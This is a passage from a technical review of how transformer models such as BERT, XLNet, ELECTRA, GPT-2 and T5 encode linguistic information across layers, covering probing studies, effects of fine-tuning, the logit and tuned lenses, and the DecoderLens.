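| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Score with all layers up to this one | 80 | 88 | 90 | 91 | 92 |

The centre of gravity is 0.1 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.5. The gains are 8, 2, 1 and 1, so the expected layer is (8 + 4 + 3 + 4) / 12, or about 1.6. Most examples in this invented task are easy, and the probe gets them right at layer 1, which lowers the expected layer. The mixing weights depend on which layers help most when the probe can use all of them.

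In BERT-large the two measures are much further apart. For many tasks the gains are highest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think that the probe can label many examples correctly using shallow cues in the early layers, and that only the hard ones need the later layers. They still report the same order on both measures: part of speech first, then phrases, dependency labels, semantic roles and coreference. They place named entities between parsing and semantic roles, but the probe already labels many of them correctly after layer 1.

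Syntactic tasks tend to depend on a few layers. Two of the semantic tasks are spread across the layers, with nearly even mixing weights and scores that keep improving up to the highest layers. One is classifying relations such as cause and effect, and the other is labelling proto-roles, which describe things like whether a participant acted on purpose. BERT-base shows the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth, so a task centred on layer 16 of 24 would be centred near layer 8 of 12.

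The order is an average, and individual sentences can depart from it. In a sentence beginning *he smoked toronto in the playoffs*, the probes on BERT-base's early layers label *toronto* as a place. In later layers, the semantic-role probe labels it as the thing that got smoked, and then the entity label changes to an organization, the sports team. Tenney and colleagues read this as the model using higher-level information to revise a lower-level decision. But probing doesn't intervene on the model, so it can't show that the semantic role caused the change. Tenney and colleagues also had to search for such sentences, which are unusual because 89% of part-of-speech tags are already correct from the embeddings.

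### Objections to the order

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the claimed order statistically, whereas the original paper had read it off charts. Of the two measures tested, only expected layer clearly supports the order. It correlates strongly with a task's place in the pipeline (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005), while centre of gravity correlates only weakly (r = 0.319, p = 0.44).

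Part of the weak result arises because a task spread evenly across the layers still gets a centre of gravity in the middle of the model. Perfectly even weights over layers 0 to 24 give a value of 12, even though the task has no particular location. Relations and proto-roles, which are supposed to come at the end of the pipeline, are close to this case.

The strong correlation has a similar weakness. Every task makes its largest gain somewhere in the first four layers, and six of the eight make it in layer 1. The tasks differ in how long the smaller gains continue afterwards. If the gains were spread evenly over all 24 layers, the expected layer would be 12.5, so a task can appear "deeper" just because its small gains continue through more layers. Niu and colleagues found that tasks later in the pipeline do have more evenly spread gains (r = −0.869, p = 0.005). They argue that the data fit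 equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic part spread more evenly. With eight tasks, it is hard to choose between this explanation and a pipeline.

Niu and colleagues also went back to a related claim by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), that BERT has surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. That study probed each of BERT's 12 layers separately on ten sentence-level tasks. The best layers were:

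| Kind of task | Task and best layer |
|---|---|
| Surface | sentence length 3, which word the sentence contains 4 |
| Syntactic | depth of the parse tree 6, sequence of top-level phrases 7, detecting two swapped neighbours 9 |
| Semantic | number of the subject 6, number of the object 7, tense 9, detecting swapped clauses 9, detecting a replaced word 12 |

The surface tasks come first, but the syntactic and semantic tasks mostly overlap. The rank correlation with the pipeline order is 0.596 for all ten tasks and only 0.269 without the surface tasks. Some of the best layers also score only slightly higher than others. For example, the tense probe's scores at layers 6 and 11 differ by only 0.3 points. The labels are debatable too, and Niu and colleagues agree that tense and number could just as well be called syntactic.

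The choice of test examples can change the order of tasks across the layers. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, studied context length, the distance in tokens that a prediction spans. For a named entity this is the length of the name, and for a dependency it is the distance between the two words. They computed expected layers in BERT-base for seven of the tasks. For four of them, including dependencies and coreference, the expected layer rises as examples with longer contexts are included.

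This can reverse a comparison. Suppose dependency labels have an expected layer of 3 for short examples and 6 for long ones, while entities have 4 and 7. Dependencies are earlier at both lengths. But if the test set has mostly long dependencies and short entities, the averages will be close to 6 for dependencies and 4 for entities, and dependencies will seem to come later. These numbers are invented, but Slobodkin and colleagues found the same pattern for these two tasks. Dependencies came earlier than entities in every length range, but later when they compared dependencies spanning nine or more tokens with entities of three to five.

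Varying the mix of lengths could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks, but the other 96% of the 5,040 possible rankings never occurred. For dependencies and entities, controlling for length even gives the textbook order. BERT's layers therefore probably do have some order, but part of the apparent progression from syntax to semantics seems to be a progression from short to long distances.

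Niu and colleagues suggest that depth may be the wrong thing to look at. Their probe, GridLoc, learns one set of weights over the tokens in each layer and another over the layers, and it recomputes both for every sentence. They trained it on the same ten sentence-level tasks, with 20 random seeds for each. The layer weights were unstable. On the swapped-neighbours task, the layer with the highest weight varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers in one run and 0.78 in another that differed only in its random seed. The token weights were much steadier, and for most sentences the same token had the highest weight at every layer. This was the subject noun or its ending in the task on the subject's number, and the conjunction in the task on swapped clauses.

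This regularity probably reflects the tasks more than BERT, since a probe for the number of the subject would have to rely on the subject in any model. The exception was the probe for parse tree depth, which used different words at different layers. On average, prepositions received the most weight at layer 3.2 and nouns at layer 7.3. The pipeline account places all parts of speech in the same early step, so prepositions and nouns should not be four layers apart.

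Results for Dutch are similar. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) probed a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT on Dutch tasks. They found that even the information used for part-of-speech tagging is spread over different parts of the network, and they suggest combining layers instead of picking the single best one.

### XLNet and ELECTRA compared with BERT

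All of this work is on BERT, and scalar mixing has a further problem when researchers compare models. The probe multiplies each layer by its weight and adds up the results, so a layer with short vectors needs a large weight to contribute much. A vector of length 1 with a weight of 0.5 contributes as much as a vector of length 10 with a weight of 0.05. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, measured these lengths in BERT and XLNet, a model that learns to predict the tokens of a text in a shuffled order. In XLNet, the embeddings are far shorter than the hidden states of the later layers. An earlier study had concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings for coreference, but Fayyaz and colleagues think the large weight only made up for the short vectors. BERT's vectors have similar lengths in all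 layers, so this affects the BERT results less, though small differences might still matter.

Fayyaz and colleagues therefore used description-length probing, on every layer separately. They report compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. Each of the 49 dependency labels costs about 5.6 bits without a probe, and a compression of 15 brings this down to about 0.37 bits. They tested the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, the model trained to detect replaced tokens. For dependency labels, the compression at every second layer was:

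| Layer | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 5.99 | 5.01 | 6.35 |
| 2 | 9.49 | 11.37 | 10.71 |
| 4 | 12.75 | 13.98 | 11.75 |
| 6 | 14.45 | 14.13 | 14.42 |
| 8 | 15.25 | 13.30 | 16.15 |
| 10 | 13.17 | 11.63 | 15.76 |
| 12 | 11.06 | 7.26 | 13.62 |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that linguistic knowledge lies earlier in XLNet than in BERT and deeper in ELECTRA. They base this on a centre of gravity, the average layer weighted by compression instead of mixing weights. For dependency labels, across all 13 levels, it is about 6.1 for XLNet, 6.5 for BERT and 6.7 for ELECTRA. The differences are small, and identical compression at every layer would give 6.0.

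For dependencies, compression peaks at layer 8 in both BERT and ELECTRA, and at layer 6 in XLNet. ELECTRA differs from BERT in how much compression remains after the peak. Its last layer retains 84% of the maximum, compared with 73% in BERT and 51% in XLNet.

Fayyaz and colleagues explain this by the training objectives. BERT and XLNet have to output particular words, so their last layers may turn a word's contextual representation back into something closer to the word alone. ELECTRA has to detect words that don't fit their context, which should require contextual information through its last layers. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because XLNet also has a different architecture. ELECTRA also had the highest compression on all five tasks. Its lead was clear on coreference (5.88, against 4.58 for BERT and 3.97 for XLNet) but negligible on named entities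 (16.88, against 16.87 for BERT).

The result may also apply to DeBERTa-v3, which uses ELECTRA's training objective, so its last layers might keep more syntax than those of the first DeBERTa, which was trained with masked language modelling. Fayyaz and colleagues did not test RoBERTa or either version of DeBERTa.

### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

A later comparison, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), probed 25 models, including DeBERTa-v3-large, two sizes of BERT, three of GPT-2, the multilingual mT5-base, and newer decoders such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. The paper exists in versions that differ in title and tasks. The version subtitled *Finding Lexical Identity and Inflectional Morphology in Modern Language Models* probes for a word's lemma, or dictionary form, and its inflection. For *raised*, the lemma is *raise* and the inflection is past tense.

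In English, linear probes predict the lemma with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers, but accuracy falls towards the last layers of every model. The fall is steepest in DeBERTa-v3, from 0.9 to 0.3, while the decoder Pythia-6.9B loses relatively little. Accuracy for inflection stays between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer of every model. The fall in lemma accuracy varies widely across the other five languages, from 0.95 to 0.25 in Turkish but only to between 0.6 and 0.8 in Russian. Li and Subramani also probed Pythia and OLMo 2 at several points during pretraining. Lemma accuracy peaked early and then slowly declined, while inflection was easy to decode throughout.

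DeBERTa-v3's steep fall fits its training objective, since a network that only detects replaced tokens does not need to tell thousands of words apart in its last layer. Together with ELECTRA's results, this would mean that replaced-token detection preserves syntax in a model's top layers while losing word identity. But no one has run both tests on the same model, and DeBERTa-v3 also differs from BERT in architecture and training data.

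The flat curves for inflection show that the models keep this information through all the layers, but they don't show at which layer a model resolves an ambiguous form. In English, you can usually tell a word's inflection from its form, so a probe can learn from the embeddings alone that *raised* is normally a past tense. Forms with two functions, such as *raise* in *to raise* and *they raise*, can be told apart only by context, and Li and Subramani did not test these separately.

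Li and Subramani find near-zero selectivity for lemmas and infer that models store lexical information by memorization. This inference is doubtful. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, which gives each word a fixed random label. A lemma is also nearly a fixed label for each word, so the two tasks are almost the same, and selectivity should be low for any vector that identifies the word.

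They also conclude that word identity becomes less linear in deeper layers, because a small neural network loses less accuracy there than a linear probe does. In the comparison across languages, however, the linear probe beats the network on lemmas by 0.2 to 0.5. The network may do badly because it has only 64 hidden units to separate thousands of lemmas.

### Word meaning and the final layer

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, studied where models represent 58 properties that psychologists measure in words, such as frequency, concreteness, how pleasant people find a word, and how quickly they recognize it. For each property, they trained linear probes on every layer of ten models to predict the human scores or corpus counts for nearly 10,000 words. Five of the models are encoders, including BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v3-large, and five are recent decoders,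 such as Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The study did not include GPT-2 or T5.

The properties appear in a similar order in all the models. Frequency is most decodable in relatively early layers, while emotional, sensory and social properties peak later. Tikhomirova and Wulff computed each property's average depth in each model and correlated these depths between pairs of models. The rank correlations were all above 0.30, and some between two encoders or two decoders exceeded 0.70. This held when they excluded frequency and the diversity of a word's contexts, which come from text statistics rather than from people. These results support a shared order better than the pipeline study's eight tasks do, although many of the 58 properties are correlated with each other. For example, people learn frequent words young and recognize them quickly.

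Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the method of obtaining a word's vector changed the results about as much as switching to a different model or architecture did. They tried three methods: entering the word by itself, placing it in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and averaging its vectors over 50 sentences from the web. Either kind of context raised the median selectivity by 0.112 and helped for all 58 properties. Words entered by themselves gave later and sharper peaks, while words in context gave flat curves that stayed at 80 to 90% of the maximum through much of the network. Comparing layer numbers across papers is therefore risky, since one study may feed in single words and another whole sentences.

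The difference between encoders and decoders cannot be attributed to architecture, because the two groups also differ in size and in how their developers trained them after pretraining. The encoders in this study have at most 570 million parameters and the decoders at least 14 billion. How widely linguistic information is spread over the layers depends more on the individual model than on whether it is an encoder or a decoder. RoBERTa-large holds the information across a broad range of layers, whereas in Qwen3-32B it peaks sharply in the middle.

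Selectivity is a probe's R² minus the R² of a probe trained on shuffled scores. By this measure, the final layer was never the best one for any property in any model. Fewer than 1% of the best layers fell within the last fifth of the network in the decoders, and 7.4% did in the encoders. The encoder figure rises to 29.7% when layers are ranked by R² alone. The R² on shuffled scores is always negative here, and it is lowest where the probe overfits most, so overfitting can raise a layer's selectivity. The evidence that late layers are poor places to find these properties is therefore stronger for the decoders than for BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

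Graichen and colleagues also recorded where probes for syntax worked best in 56 studies, and found that it was most often in the middle layers. They add that studies usually describe syntax as stronger in the middle layers, not confined to them, and that a layer one paper calls "middle" may be called "upper" in another. Their review leaves out T5, for which the nearest evidence comes from mT5-base in Li and Subramani's comparison.

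*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) tested nine current decoders from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on a large multilingual benchmark for text embeddings, the vectors that search engines and classifiers use to represent whole texts. In all nine, vectors from the second normalization step of an intermediate layer did better than the final layer's output. With vectors taken at 60% of its depth and no fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 matched a specialized 7-billion-parameter model that had ranked second when the benchmark came out.

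### What fine-tuning changes

The analyses so far mostly examined models that had only been pretrained. People usually fine-tune BERT and its relatives, which means training them further on labelled examples of one task, such as judging whether a review is positive. This can change all the weights. The new task may not need information about parse trees or entity types, so fine-tuning could overwrite it.

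Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA for five passes over MNLI, a dataset in which the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. They then repeated the probing. These are the compression values for dependency labels before and after:

| Layer | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.39 → 7.89 | 9.39 → 8.41 | 9.33 → 9.26 |
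| 3 | 10.75 → 10.29 | 13.18 → 12.44 | 10.97 → 10.93 |
| 5 | 13.57 → 12.88 | 14.00 → 13.41 | 13.54 → 13.57 |
| 8 | 15.25 → 13.61 | 13.30 → 12.19 | 16.15 → 15.15 |
| 10 | 13.17 → 11.60 | 11.63 → 9.32 | 15.76 → 14.03 |
| 12 | 11.06 → 9.76 | 7.26 → 3.08 | 13.62 → 11.98 |

Fine-tuning makes dependency labels harder to extract from nearly every layer. In BERT, ELECTRA and XLNet, the absolute loss in the last layers is the largest or close to it. The last layer's loss is 58% in XLNet, compared with 12% in both BERT and ELECTRA. Encoding a label from XLNet's last layer takes about 1.8 bits after fine-tuning, up from 0.8, which is more than it takes from the model's context-free embeddings.

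Fayyaz and colleagues describe XLNet as more prone to forgetting linguistic knowledge in its final layers during fine-tuning. At its best layer for dependencies, however, compression falls by only 4% (from 14.13 to 13.54), compared with 6% in ELECTRA and 9% in BERT, where the best layer also moves from 8 to 7. The information is still there in all three models, so a researcher who probed only the last layer would greatly overestimate how much XLNet had lost. Information about named entities even becomes slightly easier to extract from XLNet, with compression at its best layer, layer 4, rising from 15.46 to 15.79.

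Fayyaz and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience, to measure how fine-tuning changes a model without choosing a linguistic property to test. They ran 5,000 sentences through a model before and after fine-tuning and compared the pattern of similarities among the sentences' vectors at each layer. The top layers changed most in BERT and ELECTRA, and XLNet changed drastically. Fine-tuning on two other tasks, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English and classifying the sentiment of film reviews, gave consistent results.

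The two measurements differ somewhat for the lower layers. BERT's dependency information drops by about 5% in layers 1 to 5, whereas ELECTRA's hardly changes before layer 7. A layer can apparently keep the overall similarities between sentences while the syntactic labels of its words become a little harder to recover from it. Fayyaz and colleagues note that the concentration of BERT's changes in the top layers agrees with an earlier study of that model, *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020).

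Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that XLNet changed so much more because its upper layers had less specific knowledge to begin with and were more open to change. They tested how useful each layer was for MNLI by training a separate classifier on its vectors. Before fine-tuning, the most useful layers were shallow in XLNet, in the middle in BERT and deep in ELECTRA, matching where each model has its syntactic and semantic information. XLNet's last layers were no better than BERT's at that stage, and sometimes worse, but fine-tuning improved them enough for XLNet to overtake BERT. They lost most of their dependency information while becoming much better at the task, so MNLI apparently doesn't require that information at the end of the network. The model might still use it in earlier layers, and testing this would require deleting it there.

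There is less evidence for RoBERTa. Mosbach and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and probed them with sentence-level tasks. According to Fayyaz and colleagues, that study used probe accuracy to find that fine-tuning can affect the linguistic knowledge in the representations, and looked mainly at how the result depends on pooling, the method of combining token vectors into a single sentence vector. Accuracy can miss changes in this knowledge, because it can stay the same while a property becomes much harder to extract.

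Among decoders, the closest comparison is between pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions, which Li and Subramani tested for OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each pair, both versions show the same patterns: lemmas become harder to decode in later layers, while inflection stays decodable. Because a word's form largely determines both properties, they are also the ones that further training is least likely to change.

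## What intermediate layers would predict

A researcher can pass a hidden state from an intermediate layer straight to the output layer, which normally turns the last hidden state into a word. The result is an intermediate prediction, the word the model would output if it stopped at that layer. Unlike probing, the basic version of this method needs no labelled examples or control task, because it involves no training. However, the method reveals only information about which word comes next or which word is missing.

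### The logit lens on GPT-2

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the simplest version, the logit lens, in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2. GPT-2 normalizes the last hidden state, multiplies it by the output matrix W to get a score, or logit, for each word, and applies a softmax. The lens does the same to the hidden state h after an earlier layer:

softmax(LayerNorm(h) W)

In GPT-2 the last hidden state is h plus everything the later layers add to it, so the lens amounts to setting those additions to zero.

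In an invented example, GPT-2 reads *The bank raised its*, and only *rates* and *profits* compete for the next position. After layer 6 their scores are 2 and 3, so the lens predicts *profits* with a probability of 0.73. Layers 7 to 12 then add 3 to the score of *rates* and take 1 from that of *profits*. The model outputs *rates* with a probability of 0.95. (The example ignores the normalization step.)

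In the real GPT-2, the early layers' predictions are often nonsense or only loosely plausible, and later ones move fairly steadily towards the final prediction. The current input token is almost never the top prediction, even after the first layer. At *bank*, GPT-2's hidden states seem to turn into predictions of the next word almost immediately.

### When the reading fails

The logit lens relies on every layer representing words in the form that the output matrix decodes. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that layers often don't. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has the same basic design as GPT-2, the lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT, the top prediction in more than half of the layers is often the input token. All of these models are decoders trained on causal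 language modelling, so neither that architecture nor that objective guarantees interpretable predictions from the middle layers.

The logit lens can be biased even when its predictions look plausible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities for each vocabulary entry over many texts and compared them with the averages of the model's real output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by only 0.0068 bits.

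Their correction, the tuned lens, adjusts the hidden state before the output layer reads it:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b. The vector accounts for what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens wrongly sets to zero. The matrix converts the layer's hidden states into the form used by the final layer. Suppose the output matrix represents *rates* as (1, 0) and *profits* as (0, 1), but layer 6 keeps the two coordinates in the opposite order. A hidden state of (0, 3) at layer 6 then means *rates*, but the logit lens decodes it as *profits*. A matrix that swaps the coordinates gives the right word, using only information already in the hidden state.

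Belrose and colleagues trained A and b to match each model's final predictions, using about 66 million tokens per model. The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the text better in every model they tested. Translators trained for one layer also worked fairly well on neighbouring layers, which suggests that the representation changes gradually from layer to layer.

The tuned lens is partly like a probe because it is trained. It learns without labels, so training doesn't reward it for picking up facts that the model itself doesn't output. But the trained matrix can do some of the later layers' work, so a correct prediction at layer 3 doesn't prove that the model had determined the word by then. Belrose and colleagues partly addressed this by deleting the directions that most affected the tuned lens, and found that they tended to have a large effect on the model's output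 too.

A wrong or empty reading is even weaker evidence. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information the model relies on later may never appear as a top-ranked token. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes an algorithm that reconstructs a decoder's whole input from the hidden state of its last token at a given layer. Its inventors made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two inputs that shared a hidden state. A layer may therefore still contain the whole input even when the lens produces gibberish.

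### BERT's masked-word head on its middle layers

BERT's output layer, the masked-word head, predicts a missing word from the last hidden state at the mask. Using it to read earlier layers is less justified than doing the same with GPT-2's output layer. BERT rescales the running sum after every addition, whereas the logit lens and the tuned lens are both meant mainly for models that don't. BERT's head also has an extra fully connected layer, as *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) describes, while GPT-2's has only the normalization and the matrix.

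Two experiments with this head seem to contradict each other. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, gave BERT unmasked sentences and applied the unchanged head to every layer. In BERT-base, the head returned more than 80% of the input tokens at most layers. Layers 8 and 9 reproduced the sentence *it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements* exactly, but the last layer replaced *it* with a full stop and part of *bittersweet* with *sad*.

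*Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) masked a word in each sentence and checked whether the prediction head's top prediction at an earlier layer matched BERT's final prediction. The two almost never matched in the first ten of BERT-large's 24 layers.

The main difference is probably the mask. At an unmasked position, the right answer is already in the input, and the head only has to recover it. The head was trained on this case too, since BERT's training procedure leaves some of the tokens chosen for prediction unchanged. At a masked position, the layers have to build the answer from context. Kao and colleagues' result therefore shows that BERT's middle layers still resemble its input, but it is weak evidence of how early BERT predicts. Model size contributes too, because BERT-large was also the exception in their experiment, with much lower accuracy than BERT-base.

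Yom Din and colleagues then fitted a linear map from each layer to the last one, much like a tuned lens without the vector b, on 9,000 sentences from Wikipedia. These are the top three guesses for *aldridge had shoulder surgery in (mask)*:

| Layer of BERT-large | Read directly | Read through the linear map |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | fellowship, employment, agreement | time, it, her |
| 12 | cyclist, emergencies, seniors | 2009, 2008, 2010 |
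| 24 | september, november, december | the same |

Reading layer 12 directly gives guesses that seem unrelated to the kind of word that is missing. Using the map gives years, which fit the sentence about as well as the months in the model's final answer. Across 50 sentences and all layers, 85.4% of the top five guesses fitted the context with the map, compared with 52.8% without it.

They ran the same test on the 48-layer GPT-2, predicting the next word. The map again raised agreement with the final guess, by more than 20 percentage points at every layer up to 44. With the map, agreement in GPT-2's early layers was 28 to 45%, while in BERT it passed 25% at layer 3. The two models therefore look more alike with the map than without it, and much of the apparent lack of predictions in BERT's lower half comes from the form of its hidden states. Some of the early agreement may arise because a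 map could match the final guess fairly often by favouring common words such as *time*, *it* and *her*.

Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021), in *BERTnesia*, considered the original head unsuitable for earlier layers and trained a new one for each. Each head has about 24 million parameters, so the method is closer to a probe than to a lens. The results still show that predictions can get worse near the last layer. For *Rocky Balboa was born in (mask)*, the head on layer 10 of BERT-base ranked *Philadelphia* first, while the head on the last layer ranked it 26th.

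There seems to be no lens study of BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa from 2025 or 2026. DeBERTa-v3 would be hard to study this way because its main network only detects replaced tokens, so it has no word predictions to read early. The nearest recent work is on diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masks over many steps. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) applied the logit lens to one such model, MDLM. At visible positions, the lens reading matched the output more than 80% of the time from block 5 on. At masked positions, agreement at block 11 rose from 3.6% at the first step to 53.1% at the last. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found that early layers predict tokens poorly and late layers do much better. The gap between visible and masked positions supports the explanation given above for the two BERT experiments.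 *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which uses both lenses on protein models, counts only masked positions for models trained with masking.

### How the objective changes a token's path

GPT-2's layers quickly stop resembling the current token, while BERT's keep resembling it. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, made a more controlled comparison by training small transformers from scratch with three objectives: causal language modelling, masked language modelling and translation. The models had six layers, each 512 wide, and used the same English text and starting weights. Voita and colleagues studied only the encoder of the translation model.

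They measured how much a hidden state reveals about a token's identity using mutual information. They collected hidden states for five million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters of similar vectors. The mutual information between token t and cluster c is

I = Σ p(t, c) log₂ [p(t, c) / (p(t) p(c))]

summed over all pairs of token and cluster. With two equally common tokens, I is 1 bit if each cluster contains only one of them, and 0 if every cluster contains both in equal parts.

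In the causal model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer, while information about the next token rose. In the translation encoder, information about the current token fell only slightly. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

The training targets explain these paths. In *The bank raised its rates*, a causal model has to output *its* at the position of *raised*. Information about *raised* is useful only if it helps predict what follows, so the model can gradually replace it with information about the next word. A masked model has to output *raised* at that position, but it can't just copy its input, because training may have replaced the word with a mask or a random word. Voita and colleagues describe lower layers that mix in context, making the representation of the word more general, and top layers that then turn this representation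 back into a particular word.

A single token's vector can recover lost information from other positions that still hold it. A whole layer can't, because processing can't create information that has been lost. Voita and colleagues also looked at tokens that had been replaced with random ones. If *green* had replaced *raised*, for example, the vector at that position would lose information about *green* and gain information about *raised* toward the upper layers.

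A second measure gave nearly the same curves. For each of 100 words, Voita and colleagues took 1,000 occurrences, added 9,000 occurrences of easily confused words, and checked how often the nearest vectors belonged to the same word. In the causal and translation models, *is*, *are*, *was* and *were* became mixed in the upper layers, while in the masked model they separated. The findings held for two sets of training data, several data sizes and different starting weights.

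Unlike the other models, the causal model can't see later tokens, so how its representations change across layers may reflect this restriction as well as its objective. The masked model and the translation encoder both see the whole sentence, so comparing them is a fairer test of the objective's effect. Only the masked model rebuilt the token's identity, so the objective must matter by itself.

If this carries over to the large models, GPT-2's last vector at *bank* would mostly describe what may come after *bank*, while BERT's would describe *bank* itself. Comparing their last layers would then be a poor way to compare how the two models represent the sense of *bank*. This would also help explain why last layers are poor places to probe, especially in decoders.

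The evidence from the large models supports this account better for causal models than for masked ones. Under the logit lens, GPT-2's hidden states look like next-word guesses from early on. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a linear map from BERT's hidden states back to the input embeddings and checked whether the nearest token in the same passage was the right one. It was for 93% of tokens even at BERT-base's last layer, so very little of a token's identity is lost. But the rate declined gradually with depth and showed no clear recovery at the top. Li and Subramani's probes for a word's dictionary form also did worse towards the last layers, in BERT as in every other model. Both tests measure whether the identity is recoverable, whereas clusters show whether it dominates the vector, which may explain the disagreement. No one seems to have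 run Voita and colleagues' measures on BERT and GPT-2 themselves.

### Reading T5's encoder with its decoder

T5's encoder is closest to the translation encoder in that experiment, since it doesn't output words. The logit lens works on T5's decoder, but the encoder has no output matrix for the lens to use. The encoder's residual stream also doesn't continue into the decoder, which receives the encoder's last-layer output only through cross-attention.

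Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, therefore used the whole decoder as the lens. Normally the decoder receives the encoder's last layer after a normalization step f. The DecoderLens gives it layer i instead:

DecoderLens(w, i) = Dec(f(Enc(w)ᵢ))

Here w is the input text, Enc(w)ᵢ is the full set of hidden states after encoder layer i, and Dec is the decoder, which generates an answer as usual. The output is a whole text rather than the single distribution over words that the logit lens gives.

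They tested this on Flan-T5, a version of T5 with further training on instructions, in three sizes with 0.78, 3.0 and 11.3 billion parameters. All three have 24 encoder layers. The question was *What is the capital of X?* for each of the 193 member states of the United Nations, once with normal capital letters and once in lower case. For Colombia, the 3-billion-parameter model gave these answers:

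| Encoder layer | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | What |
| 3 | What is the capital of Colombia? |
| 8 | What is the capital of Colombia? |
| 12 | The capital of Colombia is Bogotá. |
| 16 | Colombians are a very friendly people. |
| 19 | Buenos Aires |
| 21 | colombia |
| 24 | bogota |

The right answer appears at layer 12, disappears, and returns at the end. Across all countries, each of the three models did better from some intermediate layer than from the top layer when the question was capitalized normally. When the question was in lower case, the top layer was always best. The smallest model repeated the question over a long stretch of layers. The mid-sized model repeated the question and country names in its lower layers. The largest model repeated the question less and reached correct answers much earlier on the capitalized questions.

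Langedijk and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer causes the difference between the two kinds of question. It splits 188 of the 193 country names into several tokens when they are in lower case, but only 87 when they are capitalized normally. The encoder may need more layers to combine the tokens of a split name before the model can retrieve the country's capital city. This is plausible but untested, and they could have checked it by comparing split and unsplit names within the capitalized set. The scoring may also contribute, because it searches for the city's name as a string and the layers differ in how they spell it, for example *Bogotá* and *bogota*.

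A more general problem with the method is that the decoder is itself a capable language model. The sentence about friendly Colombians is fluent, but the encoder may have supplied little more than the country. Langedijk and colleagues trained a small encoder-decoder to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Its decoder wrote answers in the correct format even when they fed it random noise. A well-formed answer chosen at random would be correct 29% of the time on average, and answers decoded from the embeddings and first two layers were correct less often than that.

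The later layers of this model did show a progression. For a formula that requires exactly one of "not d" and "not a" to be true, layer 3 made both variables false, as if it had processed each "not" separately. Layer 4 correctly made only *a* false. Langedijk and colleagues found similar local solutions at layer 3 for most formulas of this kind.

In the other DecoderLens experiments, early encoder layers often produced empty or irrelevant text. The researchers give the same explanation as for the logit lens, that the decoder may not be able to use information in the form those layers provide. They didn't train a translator to correct for this. Small details of the set-up also matter. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) applied the same idea to speech recognition models and found that the decoder struggled to write grammatical text without the encoder's final normalization step. *Languages in Whisper-Style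 Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) also used the DecoderLens on Whisper, a speech model. There appears to be no newer study of this kind on T5, so the evidence on its encoder comes from one instruction-tuned version and one type of question.

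## What attention heads attend to and how position enters

Researchers use probes and lenses to study hidden states, while attention weights show part of how information reached those states. The table of weights that an attention head produces for a text is called its attention pattern. For a text of five tokens, the table has five rows and five columns, and the fourth row contains the weights that the fourth token gives to all five.

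A specialized head is one whose largest weights regularly link words in a particular relation, such as a verb and its object. Any claim that a head is specialized needs a baseline. For example, objects often come two words after their verb, as in *raised its rates*, so a head that always attended two places back would link many objects to their verbs without using any grammar.

### Heads for single relations in BERT

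In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested each of BERT-base's 144 heads for grammatical relations, using newspaper text from the Penn Treebank. For every word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction, so the test required no training. They ignored BERT's special tokens, which draw a lot of attention. The table compares the best head for each relation with the best fixed offset, a rule such as "always choose the word two places to the left".

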